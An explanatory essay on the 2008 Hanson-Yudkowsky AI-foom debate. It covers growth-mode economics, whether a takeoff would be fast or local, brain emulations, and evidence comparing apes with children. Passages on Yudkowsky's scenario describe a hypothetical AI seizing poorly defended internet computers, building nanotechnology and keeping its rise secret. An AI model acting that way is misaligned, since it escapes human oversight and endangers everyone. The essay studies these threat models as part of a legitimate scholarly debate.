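# Robin Hanson's case against a local, fast AI takeoff in the 2008 foom debate, and how it has held up

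## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2008?

The AI-foom debate was an argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about what happens once machines can improve machines. Both men expected artificial intelligence to change the world more than almost anything before it. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI system might well improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world, an event he called "foom". Hanson thought this very unlikely. He expected the gains to spread through an economy of competing developers who copied, bought and sold each other's work, with none far ahead of the others. They conducted most of the argument in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared at the time.

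Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and, according to *Reason* magazine's author page "Robin Hanson", worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He worked there on "Friendly AI", the problem of how to build a machine whose goals stay good for people however powerful it gets.

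Hanson and Yudkowsky argued briefly in June 2008, but their main exchange began on 12 November and ran for about five weeks, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. MIRI later published the posts and a selection of the comments as an ebook of more than 700 pages, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The book also includes a transcript of a live debate hosted by the trading firm Jane Street Capital on 29 June 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion (smarter machines designing still smarter ones) would soon dominate a larger share of their world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Before the speeches, 45 people in the audience sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, so twenty fewer people picked a side. Hanson played down his win, saying that contrarians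 usually win such debates.

Dai and Crowley's wiki entry, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, lists one more post by Hanson, from 2014. The ebook's contents run from 2008 to 2013, so anyone who scores its predictions, as the later essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* does, has to check the year of each statement.

### The scenario

On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky explained that he expected "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "foom" he meant that the system would end up far smarter than anything else around and able to deliver quickly what would take humans decades to invent. His example was molecular nanotechnology, the manufacture of machinery at the scale of molecules. An AI might start by ordering custom proteins over the internet from laboratories with a seventy-two-hour turnaround. In the live debate he borrowed the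 phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe his scenario, in which a small team finds some deep insights, adds them to what other researchers have published, and builds a program good enough to reprogram itself.

The idea was older than either man's interest in it. Yudkowsky credited the mathematician I. J. Good, who had pointed out that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better than they were at designing machines. Hanson's complaint was that earlier accounts had been too hand-wavy to criticize. He asked Yudkowsky for a proper version, got no answer, and wrote one for him in a post titled "AI Go Foom". It goes like this:

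1. A machine intelligence can rewrite all of its source code and redesign its hardware. People understand their own brains so poorly that in practice they change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. Other things equal, then, machines have the advantage at self-improvement.
2. A mind that has no arbitrary cap on its capacity, and that concentrates on improving itself, can probably go on doing so indefinitely. It grows slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter. It also grows faster the more of its own parts it can usefully change. So a machine's intelligence must grow faster than a human brain's.
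3. Whatever its handicap at the start, the system with the faster growth rate eventually wins. If the difference is large enough, one computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to enough to take over the world.

The last step of the argument has a gap because it compares a machine only with a human brain. To take over the world, a machine would also have to outgrow other machines, which can rewrite their code too. Hanson made this point explicitly after the live debate in 2011, arguing that every competing AI team has silicon and self-modifiable software, so neither can explain why one team leaves the others behind.

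Yudkowsky didn't accept the summary as his own argument. In a reply he admitted was rushed, he described a laborer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the laborer walks at a constant speed *v*, the distance covered is *x = vt*, a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, so that *dx/dt = kx*, the distance grows exponentially, as *x = x₀e^(kt)*. Yudkowsky argued that history so far looks like a series of laborers who each walk at a roughly fixed pace. Natural selection improved brains, and brains improved science, but better science has not yet redesigned the brain. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thought closes that loop. In his view, feeding any reasonable curve fitted to the past back into itself in this way produces either a flat curve or foom, depending on whether the system starts below or above some threshold.

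Hanson answered that everything then depended on which innovations raise the growth rate and which only add to the total. Growth economists had been sorting innovations this way for decades, and he wanted to see how Yudkowsky's sorting compared with theirs.

### Common ground, and the odds

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal, as Hanson set out on 18 November in "Setting the Stage". Both thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserved thought right away. They thought it would more likely than not arrive within a century, although the rate of progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest it would arrive within the next few decades. People might build it by writing the software directly, using a few big insights and many little ones, or by copying human brains. They also agreed that long-term historical trends are somewhat informative about the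 future, but not very, and that some people should be working on how to make such machines friendly.

These shared views were unusual in 2008, and Hanson's fellow economist Bryan Caplan found them hard to accept. Writing for Econlib (2013) when the ebook came out, Caplan agreed with Hanson that a takeoff would be gradual and decentralized if it came at all. But he was surprised that Hanson, like Yudkowsky, found superintelligence plausible.

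"Setting the Stage" also put numbers on the largest difference, which was over whether a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". Yudkowsky had not supplied that second figure himself, and his published reply discusses I. J. Good but does not comment on the estimate.

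The disputed event is a narrow one, in which a single system that people have programmed directly goes from one extreme of capability to the other without warning. Hanson's position was roughly that these conditions were unlikely to hold together, but that AI would still transform the world. He didn't dismiss a chance below 1%, and at Jane Street he told the audience that somebody ought to be working on it and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. He worried that if enough people overestimated the chance of this one dramatic scenario, they would neglect other futures that he thought more likely.

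### Brain emulations first

Hanson thought the most likely future involved brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, accurate enough to behave as those brains would. He calls one an "em", though in 2008 he also wrote "bot". The route is attractive because engineers could copy a working mind without first understanding how intelligence works. Hanson projected from existing trends that this would take about two to six decades. Most veteran AI researchers thought that success with hand-written AI was many decades off, and he believed them, so he guessed that emulations would come first. Yudkowsky guessed the opposite, and Hanson described this as a modest difference.

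In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson described how brain emulation might arrive. As long as an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs a trillion dollars, nobody can raise the money. Once the cost falls below a billion, dozens of groups try, and most fail within a decade. Eventually one produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, and the news draws enormous investment to its rivals. Hanson could not imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so he found it hard to see the leader being much more than a year ahead.

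The leader then has to cut costs. The first savings are large and easy, but later ones come mostly from many small improvements. Some project starts selling emulations once they cost less than a profession's wages, then spends months or years dealing with regulators and with customers who have to reorganize their businesses. Information leaks throughout this process. The winners may make trillions, and a leading nation might even dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, Hanson could not see anyone getting far enough ahead to take over the world.

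Shulman argued that a project could scan a few experts who shared an ideology, run millions of copies of them at high speed, and so have a cartel more cohesive than any in history. He also doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a firm in private hands. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that profit-seeking firms would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, not for pathological loyalty. Neither side had any evidence about how copied people behave, but the exchange does show that even for emulations, Hanson's doubts about a runaway leader depended on leaks and rivalry.

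### Fast, or local?

Yudkowsky wrote that most people who object to the idea of a fast, local takeoff object to the "fast" part, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part. That summary is right, but Hanson took a while to arrive at this position. On 30 November he wrote that the hardest thing to believe was the speed, a growth rate on the order of one doubling an hour. A week later, in "Wrapping Up", he called locality "the real sticking point".

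The two statements are more compatible than they seem. In the earlier post, Hanson explained that he didn't object to rapid growth as such, but to a takeoff much shorter than the time by which one team leads another, or the time in which others can react. He thought historical trends gave reason to watch for a transition sometime in the next century, lasting several years, to a *global* growth rate two or three orders of magnitude faster, with output doubling every week to every month. He explained such a transition as a switch, which the economy makes now and then, to a faster "growth mode", a long period of roughly steady doubling.

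On 10 December Hanson tried to say how much more than this foom required. An AI that begins well below one human and ends up stronger than the whole world must grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, he reckoned, or about sixty doublings, and it must do so in roughly a week. That works out at one doubling every three hours or so. (The measure he had in mind was total capacity to get things done, something like economic product, on which the world comes to about ten billion humans' worth.)

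Yudkowsky said that twenty orders of magnitude of improvement in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the tail end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested that it would take some number of years to push the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, and then improve further. The next day he added that his core argument did not need a one-week foom and would still hold if the foom took two years. He reasoned that the difference between a week and a century looks large only to people. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he saw no reason for the natural speed of a foom to fall anywhere in particular within that range.

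Hanson answered that if a foom took two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that he was still talking about a *local* foom, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard-of.

If a takeoff lasts two years, speed alone doesn't establish Yudkowsky's conclusion, which also depends on whether outsiders notice and how far behind the next team is. If rivals trail by a year, as Hanson supposed they would with emulations, they will be well into their own takeoff before the leader finishes. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires either very good secrecy or a very long lead if takeoff lasts two years, but much less of both if it lasts a week.

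### Three questions

The posts often mix three separate questions about AI takeoff: how fast it would be, how local, and how continuous.

A takeoff is fast if AI goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in anywhere from hours to a few years. That range covers both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's expectations, so "fast" means little without a specific period.

A takeoff is local if one project or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world combined. Foom, in the strict sense, is a takeoff that is both fast and local.

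A takeoff is continuous if capability never leaps far above its trend, however steep the trend becomes. Yudkowsky expected leaps, and used a nuclear chain reaction to show how a smooth process can produce one. If each neutron sets off 0.9994 further neutrons on average, the reaction dies away. If each sets off 1.0006, it grows until something stops it. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI led to 0.9994 further improvements on average, a single improvement would start a series of fewer than 1,700 in total (1/(1 − 0.9994)). At 1.0006, the series would have no such limit. Yudkowsky also expected a leap when an AI suddenly gained much more computing power, for instance by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet, and another when it came to understand AI theory as well as its programmers did.

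Yudkowsky said it would count against his view if programmers could smoothly improve an AI past the level of a very smart human without setting off an intelligence explosion. He thought they might be able to improve one smoothly up to the level of an average human, though he considered this unlikely.

Hanson expected a sudden break, since past growth modes had appeared with little warning. But he wrote that the next transition would change "the growth rate rather than capabilities directly". Capabilities would start to grow much faster, without a sudden jump in their level.

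| | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Weeks or hours once the AI can strongly improve itself; two years would still make his case | A transition of several years, to a world economy that doubles every week to every month |
| **Continuity** | Leaps in capability at one or more thresholds | An abrupt change in the growth rate, with capability still building up from many small gains |
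| **Locality** | One system ends up far beyond everything else | Many rivals who trade and copy, with leads of perhaps a year |

The rows partly depend on each other. At Jane Street, an audience member asked whether a faster rise from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability would make a local outcome more likely. Both men said yes, provided all other speeds stayed the same. That condition matters to Hanson's argument because he expected them to change. He pointed out that a year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month, so a project that needs a year to take off isn't fast relative to the economy around it.

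Much of the practical advice depends on who is right about locality. If one system will end up stronger than everyone else, its values will determine what happens, and somebody has to get them right while it is still weak. Hanson's remedies were more familiar. Developers would have to show that they could pay for the harm their creations did, insurers would insist on tests, and shared standards and leaks would keep any one project from getting far ahead. These remedies depend on no party being able to ignore the others. Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group won't race ahead of humans, so people might still lose out to AIs even if Hanson was right about locality.

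Hanson's low odds rested largely on four arguments. He argued from the history of growth that sudden accelerations of the world economy are very rare and that the last few spread their gains more and more widely. He thought a mind's power comes mostly from "content", the many small modular things it knows and can do, and much less from "architecture", the few deep features of its design. He expected diminishing returns, with the easy improvements coming first and later ones being harder. And he expected trade and competition to keep developers from getting far ahead of one another, since each would depend on what the others made and learn from what they leaked.

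## Does the history of economic growth point to a worldwide takeoff?

Hanson thought the history of economic growth did point to a worldwide takeoff. He saw the human past as a few long stretches of steady growth, each much faster than the one before, and saw no good reason to assume that the industrial one would be the last. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output in the Stone Age, so the early estimates are largely based on population, on the assumption that people lived close to subsistence.

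In this picture, a growth mode can exist long before anyone notices it. Suppose an economy of 1,000 units doubles every 900 years, and inside it a new sector of one unit doubles every 15. After a century the new sector still makes up less than a tenth of the total. About fifty years later it is as large as the rest of the economy, and from then on the whole economy doubles roughly every 15 years. Most fast-growing sectors slow down before reaching that size because the rest of the economy limits them. Hanson suggested that the rare exceptions could start only once the economy had reached a certain size, density or level of technology.

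Adding up such curves fitted the data well, but it took four of them, and one had no obvious meaning. So Hanson also tried the formula *(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)*, which lets an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* help or replace each other. When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition, and the larger *a* is, the sharper the switch. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. It was 0.094 for the switch to industry, where farming and industry each improved the other's tools and freed up its workers.

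| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The first row measures the size of the largest animal brains, which Hanson admitted isn't obviously economic output. The last row looks odd because the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. In his formula, the industrial transition was only half finished, and growth was still rising toward a faster rate.

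### The next doubling time

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble one of the three earlier ones. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each of those speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson restated the case in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, using a current doubling time of 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 and 250 times. He wrote that the economy would soon double every "week to a month". But dividing 15 years (about 5,480 days) by 60 and 250 gives 91 and 22 days, so the range should have been three weeks to three months. His published range fits the older 6.3-year figure much better. In the debate he spoke more loosely of growth two or three orders of magnitude faster. At 100 times the speed, a 15-year doubling time would fall to 55 days, and at 1,000 times to 5.5 days.

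Hanson estimated in IEEE Spectrum that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from its usual ups and downs. Within two more years, it might grow a millionfold. He argued for gradual change only in any one project's share of that growth.

He also suggested a cause, which was machines that could replace human labor. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such machines would affect nearly everything, whereas even a marvelous new way of manufacturing would improve a sector worth less than 10% of US output. Factories could produce machine workers much faster than parents and schools can produce human ones, which Hanson thought might by itself double or quadruple growth. The cost of a worker would then fall as fast as the cost of computing, and the growing use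 of computers would speed up innovation in computers. This argument doesn't require machines that are smarter than people or that redesign themselves.

### Who gained from earlier transitions

A worldwide takeoff could still leave one group in charge. Hanson's second claim was that this had become less likely with each transition. His June 2008 blog post *History of Transition Inequality* starts with the first multicellular organisms, whose founding lineage was probably tiny but soon dominated the metabolism of life on Earth. At human origins, at most a few thousand individuals seem to have become the ancestors of everyone alive. When farming spread through Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers seem to have supplied only 20–50% of the later population, because the locals learned to farm quickly enough to survive. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubted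 that more than half of people today descend from them. He concluded that starting the Industrial Revolution had multiplied Western Europeans' share of descendants by less than 2.5, though half divided by 18% is nearer 2.8.

The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he offered reasons for the pattern, mainly that information had become easier to share. If groups can't learn from each other, a better method spreads only as its owners displace everyone else. Easier sharing lets neighbors copy the method and survive. Trade also helps spread the gains. Britain depended on the rest of Western Europe and gained little over it, while Western Europe as a whole gained more over outsiders. Hanson also noted that each doubling of the economy now takes fewer human generations, which leaves less time for one lineage to outbreed another. He conceded that this last reason depends on generation times,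 and it may well reverse for software that can copy itself in minutes.

The weak point in Hanson's argument is that he measures inequality by counting descendants. This makes inequality during the Industrial Revolution look mild, but Europeans conquered or colonized much of the world in that period. Hanson granted that they had gained more in output than in offspring, and a commenter objected that the inequality that matters here is inequality of power. It is hard to see a steady decline in that kind of inequality from farming to industry. A commenter on the second post added that outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a plow or a steam engine, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers. If sharing kept past gains even, the forecast depends on whether AI developers can keep secrets, which we can't determine from the history of farming.

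### Can a trend survive a change in its causes?

Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that a trend is reliable only while its causes stay the same, and AI changes the causes. Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had held for decades, but with engineers who thought at human speed. If they thought a million times faster, they would do a year's thinking in about half a minute, and there would be no reason to expect chips to keep improving at the old pace.

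Yudkowsky thought Hanson was drawing the wrong graph. Hanson plotted output against time, while Yudkowsky wanted to plot the quality of designs against the optimization that went into finding them. He used "optimization" for any process that finds the rare designs that work among a vast number that don't, as natural selection and engineers both do. The two graphs show much the same pattern as long as the optimizer stays the same. Once an AI improves its own ability to optimize, progress over time could take a completely different shape even if the relation between input and output stayed exactly the same.

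Yudkowsky gave an example that is hard to dismiss. If the next big innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would then double every seven years. He saw no reason why those drugs and an AI that rewrites itself should both lead to a doubling time of one month, which looked much too fast for the drugs and much too slow for the AI.

Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional. It was his best guess before knowing which innovation would come next, and he was not claiming that every innovation would have the same effect. That defense is fair, but it concedes a lot, because someone who already knows that the next innovation is AI should want a different estimate.

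Hanson had a better argument when he turned to Yudkowsky's own theory. If changes to the optimizer itself matter most, he said, the biggest accelerations in history should coincide with them. Yudkowsky had named writing and science as such changes. Yet few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for their farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. And the jumps to humans, farming and industry were all of similar size, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to imply that the first should be by far the largest. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't thought of farming when he listed major innovations. He cared about how fast useful information accumulates, which population size may not reflect. If wolves become better hunters but burn more energy, for example, the same prey may support fewer of them. Hanson then asked why anyone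 should expect the next such change to speed up growth if earlier ones had no clear connection with past accelerations.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed here because they trusted different kinds of ideas. Hanson preferred abstractions that many researchers had tested on many cases, and for growth in broad capability he thought those came mostly from growth economics, while Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had developed himself. Hanson never claimed that the historical series was a law. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it failed, Hanson put the chance of failure at between 1/4 and 1/2. In a comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, he also protested that his case had never rested only on projecting a new jump from the last three.

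The argument has hardly changed since. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a later restatement of Hanson's views, objects that he gives no rule for when a trend applies, and points out that nobody would use the history of economic eras to work out whether a 100-megaton bomb could kill everyone. Hanson responded that his critic offered no other way to estimate the rates. Both objections seem right. Yudkowsky's reasoning indicates the direction of change but not its speed, and as Hanson remarked in June 2008, it did not yet address how unequal the gains would be. By the time of the restatement, Hanson had softened his own estimates to a transition of roughly a decade, after which the economy would double every few months or faster.

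### How much can three jumps show?

Hanson's "remarkably precise" forecast of a next doubling time of a week or two depends on his choice between two formulas that fit the data almost equally well. His preferred formula has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for the simple sum of four curves. But the simple sum includes two small speed-ups, and applying each of its speed-ups to the present gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years. When Hanson first announced the idea, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a range of one month to four years, which conveys the uncertainty better.

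Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The model he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, because it placed the industrial transition forty years too late. The full version has since overestimated growth. It puts the midpoint of that transition in 2020, when its formula makes growth the average of the farming and industrial rates, or roughly 5.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

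The timing is even less certain. The 2000 draft dates the next transition to 1976 or 1996, which had both already passed, or to 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on what one counts and which past era one uses for comparison.

The oldest data are in doubt as well. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, checked one of Hanson's two prehistoric population figures, half a million people, and found that the original author's inputs multiply out to 9.65 million. The other figure, about 10,000 people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about a breeding population and may not include everyone alive then. These problems matter less than they might seem to, because the older estimates that Hanson had discarded imply a doubling about every 200,000 years, close to his 224,000.

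A bigger problem is that the steps may not be there at all. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted 2,000 years of population estimates with a single smooth curve on which the growth rate itself rises with size:

*growth rate = s·yᴮ*

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy, and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Von Foerster's date was Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and his prediction failed because birth rates began to fall in the decades after he published. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for this kind of growth. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, so the growth rate keeps rising. His population data went back a million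 years.

Roodman applied a version of this curve to world output and added random shocks. His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, with farming and industry appearing as small deviations. The median date for infinite output is 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest, not as a literal forecast, since infinite output would break the laws of physics.

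Hanson had considered a hyperbola himself and rejected it. His best one went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%. The comparison favors him somewhat unfairly, because a plain hyperbola has three adjustable numbers and his models have eight. The recent past is better evidence for his side. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the years remaining until it reaches infinity. Roodman's figures give about 6.5% a year in 2019, again well above the actual rate. US output per person has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year, which looks more like a mode than like part of an accelerating curve. *A note on historical economic growth* seems right to treat only the broad outline as settled: growth since the Industrial Revolution has been far faster than anything before it, and either reading could explain why.

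Roodman observes that an endless series of Hanson's steps would also go to infinity. For the future, the steps and a smooth curve differ mainly in how much warning people would get. With a smooth curve, growth should speed up gradually all along, while a new growth mode could stay hidden in the economic totals until shortly before it takes over.

### AI and growth models

More recent work by economists depends less on counting revolutions. Kremer's loop broke when richer people stopped having more children. If AI can do people's work, the loop could close again, because an economy can use its output to build more machine workers. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labor. Economists in this literature usually define explosive growth as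 more than 30% a year, a rate that doubles output every 2.6 years. Growth at that rate would still be many times slower than Hanson forecast.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results balance on a knife edge. Suppose output depends only on capital, *Y = AKᵅ*, and people reinvest a fixed share *s* of it. Capital then grows at the rate *sAKᵅ⁻¹*. If α is exactly 1, growth is steady. If α is a little below 1, growth fades away, and if it is a little above, output races off to infinity. (This is von Foerster's equation again, with α − 1 in place of *B*.)

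The objection is sound for a model with fixed technology. When output also funds research, however, Roodman finds that growth is steady only if the model's parameters take exact values. In his worked example, where a fixed supply of natural resources holds the economy back a little, the tendency to explode disappears only if a measure of how past discoveries affect new ones drops below −9. A negative value means that ideas are getting harder to find, and US data from 1930 to 2015 suggest about −3. These models support Hanson's worldwide speed-up better than three past jumps can. But they treat the world as one economy, so they can't show whether a single project would pull ahead.

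### How the start of a new mode would look

Official statistics would be slow to reveal the start of a transition like Hanson's, though nobody could miss an economy that doubled every year. In Hanson's example, where the new doubling time is 2.3 weeks, the growth rate in the first noticeable year is only 6% above its previous level, equivalent to a rise from 4% to 4.24%. The year before, it is less than 0.4% above that level. A country's growth can easily vary by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI. Yet within six years of the change becoming noticeable, the economy in his example has grown by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years.

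Output per hour of work may be more informative than total output. It counts only human hours, so it should climb steeply if machines take over a large part of the work. Total output also rises when companies buy chips and buildings for AI, even if the AI is not yet producing much.

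## What does the human leap over chimpanzees show?

Yudkowsky thought the arrival of humans was the most important of the past accelerations that Hanson counted. It changed brains themselves, while farming and industry changed what people did with them, and he expected an AI to make the same kind of change to itself. Since their lineages split about six million years ago, humans have come to build cities and satellites, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones.

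In "Recursive Self-Improvement" (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out how little extra brain this seemed to take. Human brains are about three times too large for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, about six times. Humans didn't need a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power or a thousand times as many genes. He drew a conclusion about AI from this, roughly as follows:

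1. Natural selection is a poor designer. It tries small changes to whatever already exists and has no insight into why some of them work. It worked on brains with roughly constant efficiency and resources.
2. If better brains had become much harder to find, progress should have slowed down sharply along the way.
3. It didn't. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to become *Homo sapiens* as the earlier *Homo habilis* took to become *Homo erectus*.
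4. So the search for better brains met no diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. An AI that redesigns itself would have insight, and it would also put each improvement to work on finding the next.

The third step is true but weaker than it looks. On the usual fossil dates, *habilis* to *erectus* took roughly half a million years and *erectus* to *sapiens* about 1.6 million, roughly three times as long. Those dates rule out a tenfold slowdown but not a milder one. In a 2013 paper included in the ebook, Yudkowsky started from the older *Australopithecus* instead, which makes the stretch up to *erectus* more than two million years, longer than the stretch from *erectus* to *sapiens*. Whether there was a slowdown depends on where one starts counting and how much change one credits to each stretch.

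His figures for brain size hold up better. The 2013 paper gives humans about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees. This is consistent with the earlier figure of three, which compared humans with a hypothetical primate of the same body size. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel put the human total at about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. By that measure, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger, though its wiring may differ in ways that a neuron count doesn't measure.

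Yudkowsky guessed that a modest enlargement of the brain mattered so much because it was part of a cascade, in which each change made the next more likely. In his account, apes that could model other minds began to model their own, which helped with language. Language led to politics, which rewarded wit. "We fell up the stairs," he wrote. He conceded that the human case was a single example, produced by a process very unlike human thought.

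Hanson replied on 10 December that he had "yet to comprehend this argument". Yudkowsky then explained that he did expect diminishing returns eventually, but not before the human level. He argued from the visible flaws in human thinking that they would not set in for some distance beyond it either. He thought the mental part of scientists' work could go at least a thousand times faster, because they spend so much time on red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. That seems right, since a flaw shows that there is room for improvement but not how much work the improvement would take.

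### Better brains or better copying?

In "Debating Yudkowsky", written after the 2011 debate, Hanson argued that the key human advantage was accumulating insights through culture. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but language made human culture more precise and portable, while free hands and wider travels gave people more use for it. He thought culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and much larger ones after that. If so, humans could have moved far ahead of chimpanzees without any large advance in how their brains work.

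The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends a similar view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). His examples include European explorers who starved where the locals fed their families. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals but lacked the know-how that the locals' ancestors had passed down.

Hanson added that whatever first set humans apart made their population grow faster but didn't immediately let them support a larger one. At the doubling time he had estimated for hunters, their numbers rose by less than 0.01% per generation, so nobody alive then could have noticed that a takeover had begun.

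Simple arithmetic shows how culture could have a threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill dies out at the first failure, it will reach an average of 1/(1 − *p*) people, counting the inventor. That is 10 people at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the step from 90% to 95% in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), citing simulations by Lewis and Laland in which the usefulness of culture rises steeply with copying accuracy. The effect should be larger when one skill builds on another, because the first must survive until somebody invents the second.

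This mechanism only partly helps Hanson's case. It explains how small differences between brains could lead to enormous differences in accumulated knowledge, but small changes in a mind would still have had enormous effects. The disagreement then becomes whether those changes made each individual much better at solving problems or mainly made individuals better at learning from one another.

### Apes, toddlers and puzzle boxes

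Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this directly in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a suitable tool. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outscored the apes by about the same margin on both kinds of task.

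| Share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children's brains were already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, yet this gave them no overall advantage with objects. They were far ahead at learning from other people, as one would expect from Hanson's account. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the toddlers still had most of their development ahead of them, so equal scores at this age don't imply equal abilities in adults. The children also beat both ape species on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, so Herrmann and colleagues allowed that humans might specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including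 other people's thoughts. And chimpanzees may understand more about others than these scores suggest. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) describes experiments in which they looked toward the place where somebody wrongly believed an object to be.

Culture also had to accumulate, which tests of single tasks can't measure. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) used a puzzle box with three stages that had to be solved in order. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. Four groups of chimpanzees had 30 hours with the box. Of the 33 animals, one reached the last stage and four more reached the second. Capuchin monkeys had 53 hours, and none reached the last stage. Of 35 children aged three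 and four, who worked in small groups for two and a half hours, 15 reached the last stage.

The children worked on the box together. They told each other what to do, copied each other's moves, and on 215 occasions gave away stickers they had won. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away any food. All 15 children who finished had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly copied what they saw. The chimpanzees did not do much better when the experimenters trained one animal in a group to open all three stages in front of the others.

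Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity had enabled the children to reach the last stage. But they hadn't tested children alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues did so with the same box in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020), and 9 of 35 children reached the last stage within 20 minutes without help. The difference between those 9 and the 15 who reached it in groups could easily be chance. Being in a group had a clearer effect at the start, where 27 children in the groups got past the first stage, compared with 16 of those who worked alone. The group may mostly have given them the confidence to try.

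Culture alone does not easily explain this follow-up's results. A quarter of the children tested alone did in minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees had done in 30 hours of shared access. That looks like a difference between individual minds, although the experimenter had told the children that the box held three kinds of stickers and asked them to win some. Chimpanzees could not be given those instructions.

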